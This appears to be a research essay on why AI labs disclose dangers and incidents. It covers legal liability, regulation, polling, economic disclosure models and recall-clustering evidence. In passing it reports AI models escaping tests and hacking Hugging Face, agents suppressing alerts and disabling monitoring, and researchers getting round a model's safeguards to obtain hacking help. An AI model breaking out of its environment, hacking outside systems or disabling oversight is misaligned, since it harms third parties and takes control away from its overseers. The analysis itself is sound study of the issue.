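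Labs have a legal reason to report danger, because investors who lose money can sue over a serious risk the company didn't disclose. A commentary in The State of AI argued that talk of extinction had been a low-risk way for Anthropic to stand out from its competitors until it had to make the same statements under legal liability. Anthropic also listed the Chinese hacking campaign it had reported in November 2025 among the risks to its business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Critics had called its original report of that campaign an advertisement.

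### What the Associated Press found

The Associated Press examined what the labs stood to gain in the September 2026 article carried by ABC News and Broadband Breakfast. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just called for regulation and independent testing in essays, posts and speeches at the United Nations. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, had resigned that month and called for a pause in development. The reporter, Garance Burke, interviewed analysts, experts and former government evaluators, and concluded that the companies appeared to want public favour and control over their own safety rules at a time when the midterm elections were near and they needed fresh capital.

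Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, thought the calls for caution were meant to win over investors. Rolfes also expected the largest labs to use safety as a barrier against smaller competitors. "It's genius and they're all going to make a lot of money," Rolfes said.

In reply, Anthropic pointed to its years of calls for regulation. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois cited the company's recent pause in training its most advanced models and said people want to know AI is being developed safely. Neither reply rules out a profit motive, but Burke's critics were only describing how the companies' conduct looked from outside. The article contains no internal messages and no account from anyone who helped decide when to publish a warning. It makes the motive plausible but doesn't show that it was the reason for any particular disclosure.

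The investigation also concerned calls for regulation more than reports of incidents. One of its main critics, Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, suggested that labs would rather not discuss incidents at all. She argued that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present problems. The article's examples of these include hacking by AI models, surveillance, warfare and the environmental effects of data centres. If Shoker is right, a lab has good reason to publish an essay about superintelligence after a rival's break-in, but not to report its own break-in.

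### Customers and rules

If warnings about hacking help labs sell products, the most obvious customers are buyers of security software. OpenAI's July post and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos both offered some defenders access to models. Testing whether such warnings increase sales would require sales figures for each company's security products before and after the announcements, but coverage of Anthropic's listing gave only total revenue.

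Those totals do rule out a mass departure of customers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, when it published its July report of three break-ins, was about $16.96 billion, up 47% on the second quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). The report could still have done harm. The company's total of $33.24 billion for the first nine months implies that revenue had risen more than 140% in the second quarter, from roughly $4.7 billion to $11.5 billion. Growth therefore slowed sharply in the quarter of the report, though no company could have kept up the earlier pace for long.

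A lab could also lose business because of its principles rather than its reports. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August. In September, an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

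Labs could also gain by shaping the rules they must follow. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) recalls that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and endorsed SB 53, a much weaker law that took effect in 2026. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal agency that tests AI models, told the Associated Press that the companies were promising to design their own audits and choose their own evaluators, not asking for more oversight from that agency. Stosz now works for an evaluation organisation that has tested the labs' systems, so Stosz's employer also has an interest in how those audits are designed.

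These examples show which rules the labs prefer, but not that warnings helped to secure them. In Washington the warnings had achieved little by the autumn. Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that three AI bills were before the Senate in September with no timetable for a vote. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told the Associated Press that the labs' talk was a way to use up political will without doing anything useful. His theory is hard to test, because Congress would also have done nothing if the warnings had had no effect.

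In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company also says that it expects to keep speaking out.

### What the authorities did

The table lists the main official actions against the two labs and the bill that would have affected them most directly.

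| Action in 2026 | What prompted it | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| US order restricting Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Amazon researchers obtained hacking help from Fable | Government lifted the order on 30 June |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | Concern about catastrophic harm from AI | No sign of a vote |
| Letters from members of Congress, July and August | Break-ins by AI models | OpenAI refused to answer a question about similar cases, according to one member |
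| Letter from 15 Republican state attorneys general, 3 August | Hugging Face break-in | Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August |
| California subpoena, announced 1 October | Hugging Face break-in and wider security risks | California sued OpenAI on 16 November |
| Delaware subpoena, reported 2 November | Hugging Face break-in | Investigation open |

The order against Fable was the most abrupt of these measures, but Anthropic did not bring it on by reporting danger. The company had released the model on 9 June with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Amazon's researchers got round them, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and the government then barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable and the related but more powerful Mythos 5. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the order gave no specific details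 of the security concern and forced it to switch the models off for every customer.

Anthropic responded by playing down Fable's abilities, arguing that any sufficiently capable model, including an older one of its own, could have found the same flaw and produced the same attack. In April the company had presented the hacking skill of Mythos Preview, a closely related model, as a turning point. Both statements can be true, since Mythos Preview could do far more than the Amazon researchers had asked of Fable. But Anthropic's change of emphasis suggests that labs benefit from a reputation for dangerous capabilities only until a government acts on it.

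Fable came back on 1 July, after a 19-day suspension, with extra safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity requests. Some users complained that it had become worse at coding and biology. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to new models for testing, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate attacks on safeguards. It hoped this work would become the basis of industry-wide rules, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic thus gained some influence over regulation, but it probably didn't want its best model suspended to get it.

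The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Officials seem to have been reacting to what the models could do. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos in April may have made officials more ready to act in June, but nobody has shown that the warnings had this effect.

Congress was slower. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI's admission, too soon for the admission to have been the main reason for writing it. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. In September,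 Senator John Kennedy proposed a separate bill that would leave the shutdown decision to the companies. On 16 September, Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

Members of Congress also wrote to the labs. Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI on 31 July about its security guardrails and testing environments. Representative Greg Casar and colleagues called for hearings and a full investigation in another letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Senator Blunt Rochester wrote to both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Such letters are embarrassing, but the labs do not have to answer them. State attorneys general could do more, because they can issue subpoenas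 and sue.

### OpenAI's disclosures as evidence against it

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 Republican colleagues told OpenAI on 3 August that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They demanded that it stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could control the tests. They also told it to preserve 11 categories of documents, and took the wording of some from OpenAI's own post about the break-in. One category covered everything OpenAI had on its models' use of exposed passwords at other companies, which it had disclosed six days earlier.

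Alabama then subpoenaed OpenAI, as the state attorney general's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on 24 August. California announced its own subpoena on 1 October, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Delaware also subpoenaed OpenAI, a year after approving its conversion into a for-profit company, as Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

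Most of this trouble probably came from the break-in, not from OpenAI's decision to report it. Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI and had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so silence would have been unlikely to keep investigators away and might have made matters worse.

California's lawsuit is better evidence that reporting itself can hurt a lab. Attorney General Rob Bonta cited two of OpenAI's recent publications, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The first, from early October, reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The second, a month later, reported that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. A company's lawyers could reasonably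 conclude that publishing less is safer.

But Bonta also accused OpenAI of too little transparency and of misleading the public about safety. In a statement carried by AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), he called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that it had worked extensively and transparently to deal with misbehaving models, and that the state was singling it out over a problem every major lab had found. OpenAI's candour had not prevented the lawsuit, though a court could still take that candour into account. OpenAI had also kept quiet about other incidents, such as the one involving the German wiki, so its experience is a poor guide to how the authorities would treat a lab that reported everything promptly.

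### What the public makes of the warnings

*What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cited three 2026 surveys that found many Americans uneasy about AI. Gallup found that nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up sharply from a year earlier, and that trust in businesses' use of AI had fallen after two years of gains. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, even as more of them used it. Pew found that most Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, and that only a small minority expected its effects over the next two decades to be positive overall.

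Gioino blamed the labs' warnings for some of this distrust. Airlines learned decades ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising because it made passengers think of crashes, and Gioino thought Anthropic was making the mistake they had learned to avoid. Gioino argued that talk of catastrophic risk impresses engineers, corporate buyers and investors, who take it as a sign of diligence, but frightens everyone else. Amodei disagreed and said people distrust AI because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised. The polls don't show who is right, because respondents did not say what had caused their distrust. The polls also don't show whether people regard safety warnings as marketing. It would be useful to ask people that directly, with separate questions about warnings of future danger and admissions of past accidents.

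The closest evidence comes from Engagious, a firm that tests political messages. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests in July & August 2026* describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

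In the first round, the script cited warnings from Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's models escaping and hacking Hugging Face, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed believable, and many participants were horrified.

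The firm's summary omits the number of participants and all dial scores, so readers can't tell how large the effect was or whether chance could explain it. Between rounds, Engagious also dropped the script's argument that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. A better test would randomly assign people to hear either the executives' warnings or the Hugging Face story, with everything else the same.

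If the result holds up, a real accident is more persuasive than a chief executive's prediction, at least among conservatives. Incident reports would then be an effective way to publicise the dangers of AI, but they would not necessarily be good publicity for the lab that had the accident. Engagious used the story to argue for government testing, compulsory incident reports and a kill switch, and to suggest that the companies did not take safety seriously. Most participants had not heard of the break-in before they arrived, although it was among the year's most prominent AI stories, so a lab that reported an accident to get the general public's attention would have got little.

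### Control, and who reports first

Corporate buyers have reason to treat a report of a dangerous capability differently from a report of an accident. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, a buyer could conclude that the model was powerful and that Anthropic was careful. After the Hugging Face attack, a buyer could conclude that OpenAI's model was powerful, but hardly that OpenAI was careful. Matching rivals for publicity is therefore more plausible for reports of capabilities than for admissions that a lab lost control.

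Even a capability report can hurt a lab if the safeguards fail, as Anthropic learned with Fable. Investors, customers and prosecutors also all read the same post, so a sentence that makes a model sound formidable to investors or customers may help prosecutors prove that the company was reckless.

An accident at one lab can also damage its competitors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious accident with any company's advanced AI could harm the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. So after a rival's accident, a lab has more to gain by showing that it is different, as Anthropic tried to do in July, than by showing that its own models are just as dangerous.

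The legal consequences fell mainly on OpenAI, the lab that reported first. The Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI four days after Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins of its own, but they did not mention Anthropic, and California sued only OpenAI. OpenAI's conduct was also more serious on the published evidence, so reporting first may have made little difference. In November, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to stop further development of the technology, regardless of what each had disclosed.

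If prosecutors concentrate on the first lab to admit an accident, other labs have a reason to let a rival report first, as sheltering predicts. Anthropic could not have counted on prosecutors doing this when it published on 30 July, because the attorneys general had not yet written to anyone.

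## Economic models of when a firm reveals bad news

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied why firms withhold bad news, mostly by looking at what companies choose to tell shareholders or customers. In their models, a rival's report can lead a firm to disclose its own bad news even when it has no interest in publicity.

### Why silence should fail

In the simplest model, firms hide nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined someone selling boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows how many are in it. The seller can say nothing, or something vague such as "at least three", but is not allowed to lie, because buyers can easily count the apples afterwards.

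Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and buyers pay for the number they expect. If sellers always kept quiet, buyers would expect 50 apples, so a seller with more than 50 would gain by saying so. Buyers would then expect only 25 apples from a silent seller, so a seller with more than 25 would speak too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until buyers assume that a silent seller's box is empty. Grossman showed that it happens even with a monopolist who will never meet the same customers again, so it doesn't depend on competition.

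Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several facts about a product and can hide any of them but can't falsify them. Buyers assume that whatever he leaves out is very unfavourable, so he does best by telling them everything. Milgrom admitted that this takes a strong assumption, that buyers can check both the facts they hear and the statement "I have reported everything I know".

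Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Most people likewise hear about only one or two results from a long system card. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), a study of how buyers choose between AI systems, warns that suppliers can also curate what goes into these voluntary documents. Milgrom's buyers aren't fooled by such selection because they know how the salesman chose, but the public may not allow for it.

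If audiences assumed the worst about a silent lab, as Grossman's buyers do about a silent apple seller, a lab would gain nothing by keeping quiet and wouldn't need a rival's report to prompt it to disclose. Google kept quiet about its break-ins for seven weeks, which suggests that Google, at least, did not expect its audience to assume the worst.

### When disclosure is costly

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a fixed cost of disclosure. A firm may have to pay to prove what it says, or its report may help competitors, regulators or people who want to sue it.

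Suppose that announcing the number of apples costs the seller as much as ten apples are worth. A seller with 15 would be left with the value of five after paying to announce them, and may do better by saying nothing. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give a general rule for such cases. If x is the value of what the firm knows, c the cost of disclosing it and P the price that buyers pay a silent firm, the firm discloses when

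x − c ≥ P, where P = E(x | x < P + c).

The second part means that buyers pay a silent firm the average value of all the firms that would choose silence. If every number of apples is equally likely, P is 10 and the seller announces the number only when it is 20 or more. Buyers can no longer conclude from silence that the box is empty, because it might hold as many as 19 apples, too few to be worth announcing.

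Richarson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), summarising Verrecchia's work, notes that the threshold for speaking rises with the cost. If the cost in the example falls from ten apples to six, the threshold falls from 20 to 12, and a seller with 15 apples who had kept quiet now speaks. Zhu's lecture slides, *Verrecchia (1983)*, point out that the cost may fall over time, which could help explain why companies report some results late.

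A rival's report could suddenly make disclosure less damaging for a lab, if a second accident shocks people less than the first. This is how sheltering would work. The same report could also make disclosure more damaging by alerting prosecutors, which would give the lab more reason to stay quiet. The model shows how a change in this damage affects disclosure, but only evidence can show whether the damage rose or fell.

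Verrecchia also found that firms are more willing to disclose precise information, because withholding it harms them more. Other things being equal, a lab should therefore be more willing to report a confirmed break-in than a few odd log entries.

Bertomeu and colleagues let the cost of disclosure vary from firm to firm and assume that only the firm knows its own, so outsiders can't tell whether a silent firm has bad news or high costs. A firm with low costs may publish quite unfavourable news, so a report like OpenAI's in November, on Astra's poor safety work, could be worth publishing even if it was unflattering. They also show that if the worst possible news is bad enough and likely enough, buyers will pay so little to a silent firm that even firms with bad news reveal it despite the cost. That could matter for AI labs, since some of their audience fears a catastrophe and might be relieved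 to hear of an ordinary accident.

### When outsiders cannot tell what the firm knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price but not change the company's future earnings. The paper's explanation is that investors don't know whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with none. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this explanation further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

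Suppose now that some apple sellers have not counted their apples and can't prove it. Buyers who meet a silent seller have to allow for an honest one with an average box. If p is the probability that the seller has counted, and announcing the number is free again, the seller speaks only when the box is fuller than

√(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)),

as a share of a full box. When buyers think there is a 50% chance that the seller has counted, the threshold is about 41 apples. At 90% it falls to about 24, and at 99% to about 9. When buyers are certain, it falls to zero, which is Grossman's result.

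A lab that has not searched its records is like the seller who has not counted. Anthropic seems to have been in that position until its July review, and outsiders could not have distinguished its silence from that of a lab hiding a break-in. Even after a search, a lab may not know about every incident. Anthropic's first scan was incomplete, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) points out that the company's offline monitoring does not cover all internal use of its models.

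If a firm becomes more likely to have learned something as the months pass, investors grow less willing to attribute its silence to ignorance. The threshold for disclosure then falls, so the firm releases moderately bad news fairly soon and very bad news late. If labs behave like this, the delay between discovery and publication should be longest for their worst incidents. Testing this prediction would require reliable discovery dates.

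### Why one report leads to another

These models include only one firm. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) begins with cases in which many firms made similar announcements. After Citibank revealed how many of its loans to poor countries were in default, other large banks did the same. Waste companies followed Chambers Development in writing off some of their disposal costs, and insurers disclosed, one after another, their possible losses from hurricanes and earthquakes.

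In their model, several firms may each receive information, and each can disclose it in either of two periods. If one firm has received information, the others are more likely to have received some too, but whether its news is good or bad is unrelated to whether theirs is. Each disclosure in the first period therefore makes investors more suspicious of the firms still silent, which leads more of them to disclose in the second.

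To see how large this effect can be in the apple market, suppose that a neighbouring seller announces a number, and buyers then raise their estimate of the probability that our seller has counted, from 50% to 90%. The threshold for disclosure falls from 41 apples to 24. A seller with 30 apples now discloses the number, although the box is unchanged and the neighbour's report contained nothing about it. A seller with 15 still stays quiet. So a rival's report leads firms to disclose moderately bad news but keep hiding the worst, much as sheltering would.

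Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, model firms that learn things at unrelated times, but what they learn is related because the same conditions affect the whole industry. Each firm's manager wants to keep the share price high and chooses when to release its news, which can't be taken back. Public news about the industry arrives at some point, and in an extension of the model, that public news is a rival's disclosure.

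Bad public news might lead a firm to reveal bad news of its own. Suppose buyers offer the price of 50 apples for an unlabelled box that the seller knows holds 45. The seller says nothing, because revealing the number would lower the offer. If buyers then hear that frost has damaged the crop and cut their offer to the price of 35 apples, the seller can raise it by announcing that the box holds 45.

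However, Acharya and colleagues showed that this is not enough to produce clusters. The frost lowers buyers' expectations, but it also makes the box less likely to hold at least 45 apples. If sellers can speak only after the weather report, the two effects cancel exactly under fairly general conditions, and sellers are no more likely to speak after a frost than after a good summer.

The result changes if sellers could have spoken earlier. Those with full boxes will already have done so. There are fewer of them in a bad year, so more sellers are left holding middling news. When the public news is bad enough, the threshold drops below its earlier level, and some of these sellers speak immediately. Worse public news makes this more likely, while good public news slows later disclosures. The model therefore predicts clusters of bad news but not of good news, whereas Dye and Sridharan's predicts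 both.

Sellers also have a reason to stay silent before a crop report. A seller who announces 55 apples today gives up the higher price that a good report might bring tomorrow. If everyone knows when the report is due, voluntary disclosures should nearly stop just before it, which Acharya calls an "information blackout". AI labs seldom know when a rival will report an accident, but a rival's planned model launch, with its system card, could have a similar effect.

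The July disclosures have features of both models. The faulty Irregular test gave several labs related news, but the labs learned of their incidents at related times, which Acharya and colleagues deliberately rule out. Dye and Sridharan's assumption is closer to the facts, although firms in their model receive information by chance, while a lab may have to look for it.

Jung and Kwon suggested that if investors learn bad news from another source and managers then reveal that things are not as bad as feared, the managers had probably been withholding what they knew. Anthropic appears to have found its incidents only after OpenAI's report, so its July report is probably not an example of this, even though it compared the company's case favourably with OpenAI's. The test is therefore useful only when outsiders can establish when a firm discovered its bad news.

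### A worked example

In an invented example, a firm knows about an accident at its own laboratory that nobody else has noticed. Reporting it would cost the firm 10 in lawsuits, lost customers and staff time. If someone else exposed it, the firm would lose 60. The chance of exposure is 10%, so the expected cost of concealing the accident is only 6, and the firm doesn't report it.

Then a rival reports a similar accident. The firm's own accident would now look less unusual, so reporting it would cost only 6. Journalists and investigators also start asking every firm in the industry the same questions, which raises the chance of exposure to 25%. Concealment now has an expected cost of 15, so the firm reports its accident soon after its rival, even though doing so brings it no attention that it wants.

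The table adds three variations, to show which change matters.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's report | 10 | 10% | 6 | Silence |
| After the rival's report | 6 | 25% | 15 | Reporting |
| Only the chance of exposure changes | 10 | 25% | 15 | Reporting |
| Only the cost of reporting changes | 6 | 10% | 6 | Neither |
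| Nothing changes except that publicity is now worth 5 | 5 | 10% | 6 | Reporting |

With these numbers, the greater risk of exposure alone is enough to make the firm report, while the lower cost of reporting alone would leave it indifferent between reporting and staying silent. A firm that follows its rival because of the greater risk is close to being forced to disclose, even if no journalist has contacted it yet. A firm is sheltering if it also needs the lower cost to make reporting worthwhile.

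In the last row, a firm that wants publicity reports at the same moment as one that fears exposure, so an observer can't infer the motive from the date alone. If publicity had been worth 5 all along, though, the firm would have reported its accident before the rival did. To tell the two firms apart, an observer would have to find out whether the risk of exposure had risen, for instance because a contractor or a victim had begun to talk.

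A firm might also deliberately wait for a rival to report first. Suppose exposure would cost 120, so that concealing the accident for good has an expected cost of 12 and the firm would rather report it for 10. Suppose also that the firm knows a rival will report in a month, and that the chance of exposure before then is 2%. Waiting has an expected cost of about 8.3, which is 2% of 120 plus 98% of 6, the cost of reporting after the rival. The firm therefore keeps quiet for the month, although without the rival it would have reported at once.

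### Where the models fit labs badly

These models assume that everyone agrees on which news is bad. In the apple market, more apples are always better. By contrast, a break-in by an AI model is bad news to a prosecutor but may impress an investor. Bertomeu and colleagues allow for disclosures that benefit the firm, for example by revealing a competitive advantage that discourages rivals. If announcing any number of apples brought a benefit instead of a cost, every seller would announce immediately. AI labs do not always disclose immediately, as OpenAI's silence about the German wiki showed.

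The prediction about clusters also depends on what counts as bad news. If investors think that a rival's break-in shows how powerful AI has become, the break-in is good news for the industry. Acharya and colleagues' model then predicts that other labs will be slower to disclose, which is the opposite of publicity matching. Explaining publicity matching requires a different model, in which a rival's report draws attention that a lab can share. Even that model might not predict matching, because journalists may find a second break-in less interesting than the first.

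Acharya and colleagues assume that a firm loses nothing by waiting, although they acknowledge that a firm with a secret may have to carry on as if nothing were wrong. For a lab, this could be risky. If it knows that its tests are connected to the internet by mistake, it can keep running them and risk another break-in, or stop and risk someone asking why. The firms in their model also reveal everything or nothing. OpenAI disclosed details of the Hugging Face attack in stages over five weeks, and a lab that can do that can respond to a rival by revealing a small part of what it knows.

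Recent formal work on AI labs deals with decisions related to disclosure. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI when going too far ahead of safety research could ruin both. Each is more likely to hold back if it can see what the other is doing. If a firm's progress stays hidden until deployment, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Delaying a report of new capabilities can therefore do harm even if the full report eventually comes out. The model doesn't cover accidents or the choice of when to admit them.

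Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, asked how a lab should release a model that can help both hackers and the people defending against them. They found that giving it to defenders first was best for both the defenders and the lab. Their game has only one lab, so the lab's decision can't be a reply to a competitor. Two labs that each followed this advice would both announce restricted models when their models reached the same level of skill, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in the spring of 2026. The finding depends on estimates of hacking skill that the researchers obtained from a panel of language models.

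### The decision to search

Unlike the manager in Dye's model, who either receives information or does not, a lab can decide whether to look for it. Extending the invented figures from the worked example shows how a rival's report affects that decision. Suppose the lab thinks there is a 50% chance that its logs contain evidence of a break-in, and that a search would certainly find it.

Before the rival's report, a lab that doesn't search faces an expected cost of 3, which is half of 6. Searching would only add the cost of the search, because the lab would conceal anything it found and face the same risk of exposure.

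After the rival's report, the expected cost of not searching rises to 7.5, which is half of 15. A lab that searches has a 50% chance of finding something and reporting it at a cost of 6, so its expected cost is 3 plus the cost of the search. It should search if the search costs less than 4.5. The rival's report may also make the lab think a break-in is more likely than 50%, which would strengthen the case for searching. This kind of prompted search doesn't require the lab to have been hiding a finding or to want attention, but it does imply that the lab had earlier expected not searching to cost less.

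The calculation also depends on how regulators and customers treat a lab that didn't know about a break-in. Suppose exposure costs a lab 60 if it knew about the break-in but only 30 if it had never looked. Then not searching has an expected cost of 3.75 after the rival's report, and a search is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.75. If regulators and customers are much more forgiving of labs that didn't know, a lab may do best to leave its logs unread, even after a rival has shown what they might contain.

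## Peer timing measured in other industries

Carmakers, drug firms and other large companies disclose bad news far more often than AI labs do. Researchers have used these disclosures to measure whether one firm's report speeds up the next, and whether firms that report later lose less. They found good evidence of firms sheltering behind rivals' reports in car recalls and profit warnings, but found nearly the opposite among drug firms.

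### Whether one report speeds up the next

An earnings warning is a company's notice to investors that its profits will be lower than they expect. In *Within-industry timing of earnings warnings*, Tse and Tucker (2010) reasoned that managers would prefer to warn soon after other companies in their industry, because the shortfall would then look less like the managers' fault. They found that companies did bring their warnings forward after a peer issued one.

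Their method was duration analysis, which often uses a hazard model. A hazard model estimates the chance that a firm that has not yet reported will do so on a given day, and how much a rival's report changes that chance. A common version is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βR + γX).

Here h₀(t) is the usual chance of a report on day t, R is the number of rivals that have reported recently, and X is anything else that might lead to a report, such as falling sales across the industry. If β is zero, rivals' reports don't change the chance. In an invented example, if a firm has a 1% chance of warning on any day and a rival's warning multiplies this by 1.5, its chance of warning within ten days rises from 9.6% to 14%.

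A hazard model can also detect reactions that would be missed by comparing how many reports a firm makes before and after its rival's. If two firms follow each other equally often, each will have extra reports both before and after its rival's, so the two counts would be similar and would suggest that neither firm was reacting.

Tse and Tucker tested two innocent explanations for the clusters. One was a common cause, such as an industry-wide slump that reduced everyone's profits at once. The other, which resembles prompted search, was that managers learned from a peer's warning that demand was weaker than expected. They concluded that the clusters were mainly due to herding, in which managers imitate each other's timing. Acharya and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, note that good news did not cluster in the same way, which is what we would expect if managers were looking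 for cover. But researchers can only allow for the shocks they have measured, so two managers who had both just lost orders from the same customer could look like imitators.

Carmakers also seem to react to each other. Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding in the Herd*, examined 3,117 car recalls over 48 years. They used a Hawkes process, a model that seismologists also use for the aftershocks of earthquakes. Each recall temporarily raises the expected rate of recalls by other makers:

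λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ θe^(−ω(t − s)).

The background rate, μ(t), depends on the maker, the quarter of the year, and the number, age and sales of the maker's models. The sum runs over other makers' recent recalls, each on an earlier date s. Each recall initially adds θ to the rate, and ω sets how quickly this increase fades.

73% of recalls were in clusters under this method. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days, and included 7.6 recalls after the first.

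The clustering is modest. Carmakers announced a recall every 5.6 days on average over the whole period, and about every 4.5 days within a typical cluster. In a simpler test, the chance of a recall was between 2% and 8% above its usual level on each of the 15 days after an earlier one. Carmakers seem to react to each other, but many of the recalls in a cluster would probably have come out at about the same time anyway.

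### Imitation or a shared fault

The model's background rate can vary from one quarter to the next, so it accounts for a long period of pressure from regulators. But a two-week burst of pressure, or a faulty part that several makers had bought from the same supplier, could still be mistaken for imitation.

We can test the faulty-part explanation with the recall data. Only 81 of the 266 clusters included a later recall involving the same type of component as the first. Of the 71 clusters that began with a brake recall, 23 (32%) included another. That is less than chance would produce. Brakes accounted for 14% of all later recalls, and the 71 clusters averaged 8.6 later recalls each. If the later faults were unrelated to the first, the chance of at least one more brake recall would be about 1 − 0.86^8.6, or 73%. Clusters vary in size, which lowers that figure, but probably not to 32%.

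Most carmakers that followed a rival's recall with their own were therefore reporting a different fault. If the rival's recall had led them to check their own cars for the same problem, they would have reported the same fault. Sheltering explains this better than prompted search or a shared supplier does.

The AI labs' disclosures in the summer of 2026 look different from those of carmakers. Anthropic, Meta and Google all reported break-ins during tests, as OpenAI had already done. If they had behaved like carmakers, more of them would have reported an unrelated failure instead.

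New rules can also make firms appear to imitate each other. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues) found that drug firms disclosed more trial results, and disclosed them sooner, after US regulators changed the reporting requirements in 2017. Anyone who compared the firms' disclosure dates without knowing about the change could have thought the firms were copying each other.

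### Whether later reporters lose less

Researchers measure what an announcement costs a firm by comparing its share price with the price they would have expected without the announcement. Mukherjee and colleagues did this separately for the first recall in each cluster and for the later ones.

| Days around the recall | Average change after a first recall | Average change after a later recall |
|---|---|---|
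| 1 before to 5 after | −0.89% | −0.22% |
| 5 before to 5 after | −0.67% | −0.16% |
| 5 before to 15 after | −0.39% | −0.16% |
| 5 before to 30 after | −0.05% | −0.03% |

According to the study's summary, the penalty for going first is up to 67% larger than the penalty for following, but the averages show a wider gap. Over the shortest period in the table, the first carmaker lost about four times as much as a follower, a difference of 0.67 percentage points. That difference is about $200 million for a carmaker worth $30 billion, the average in the study.

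The saving was smaller for makers that waited longer after the first recall, and it didn't last. Within a month, neither group's losses could be distinguished from ordinary share-price movements. Over the period that ended 15 days after the first maker's announcement, its shares also did about 0.08 percentage points better for each later recall by a rival. If AI labs are similar, OpenAI may have benefited when Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own break-ins.

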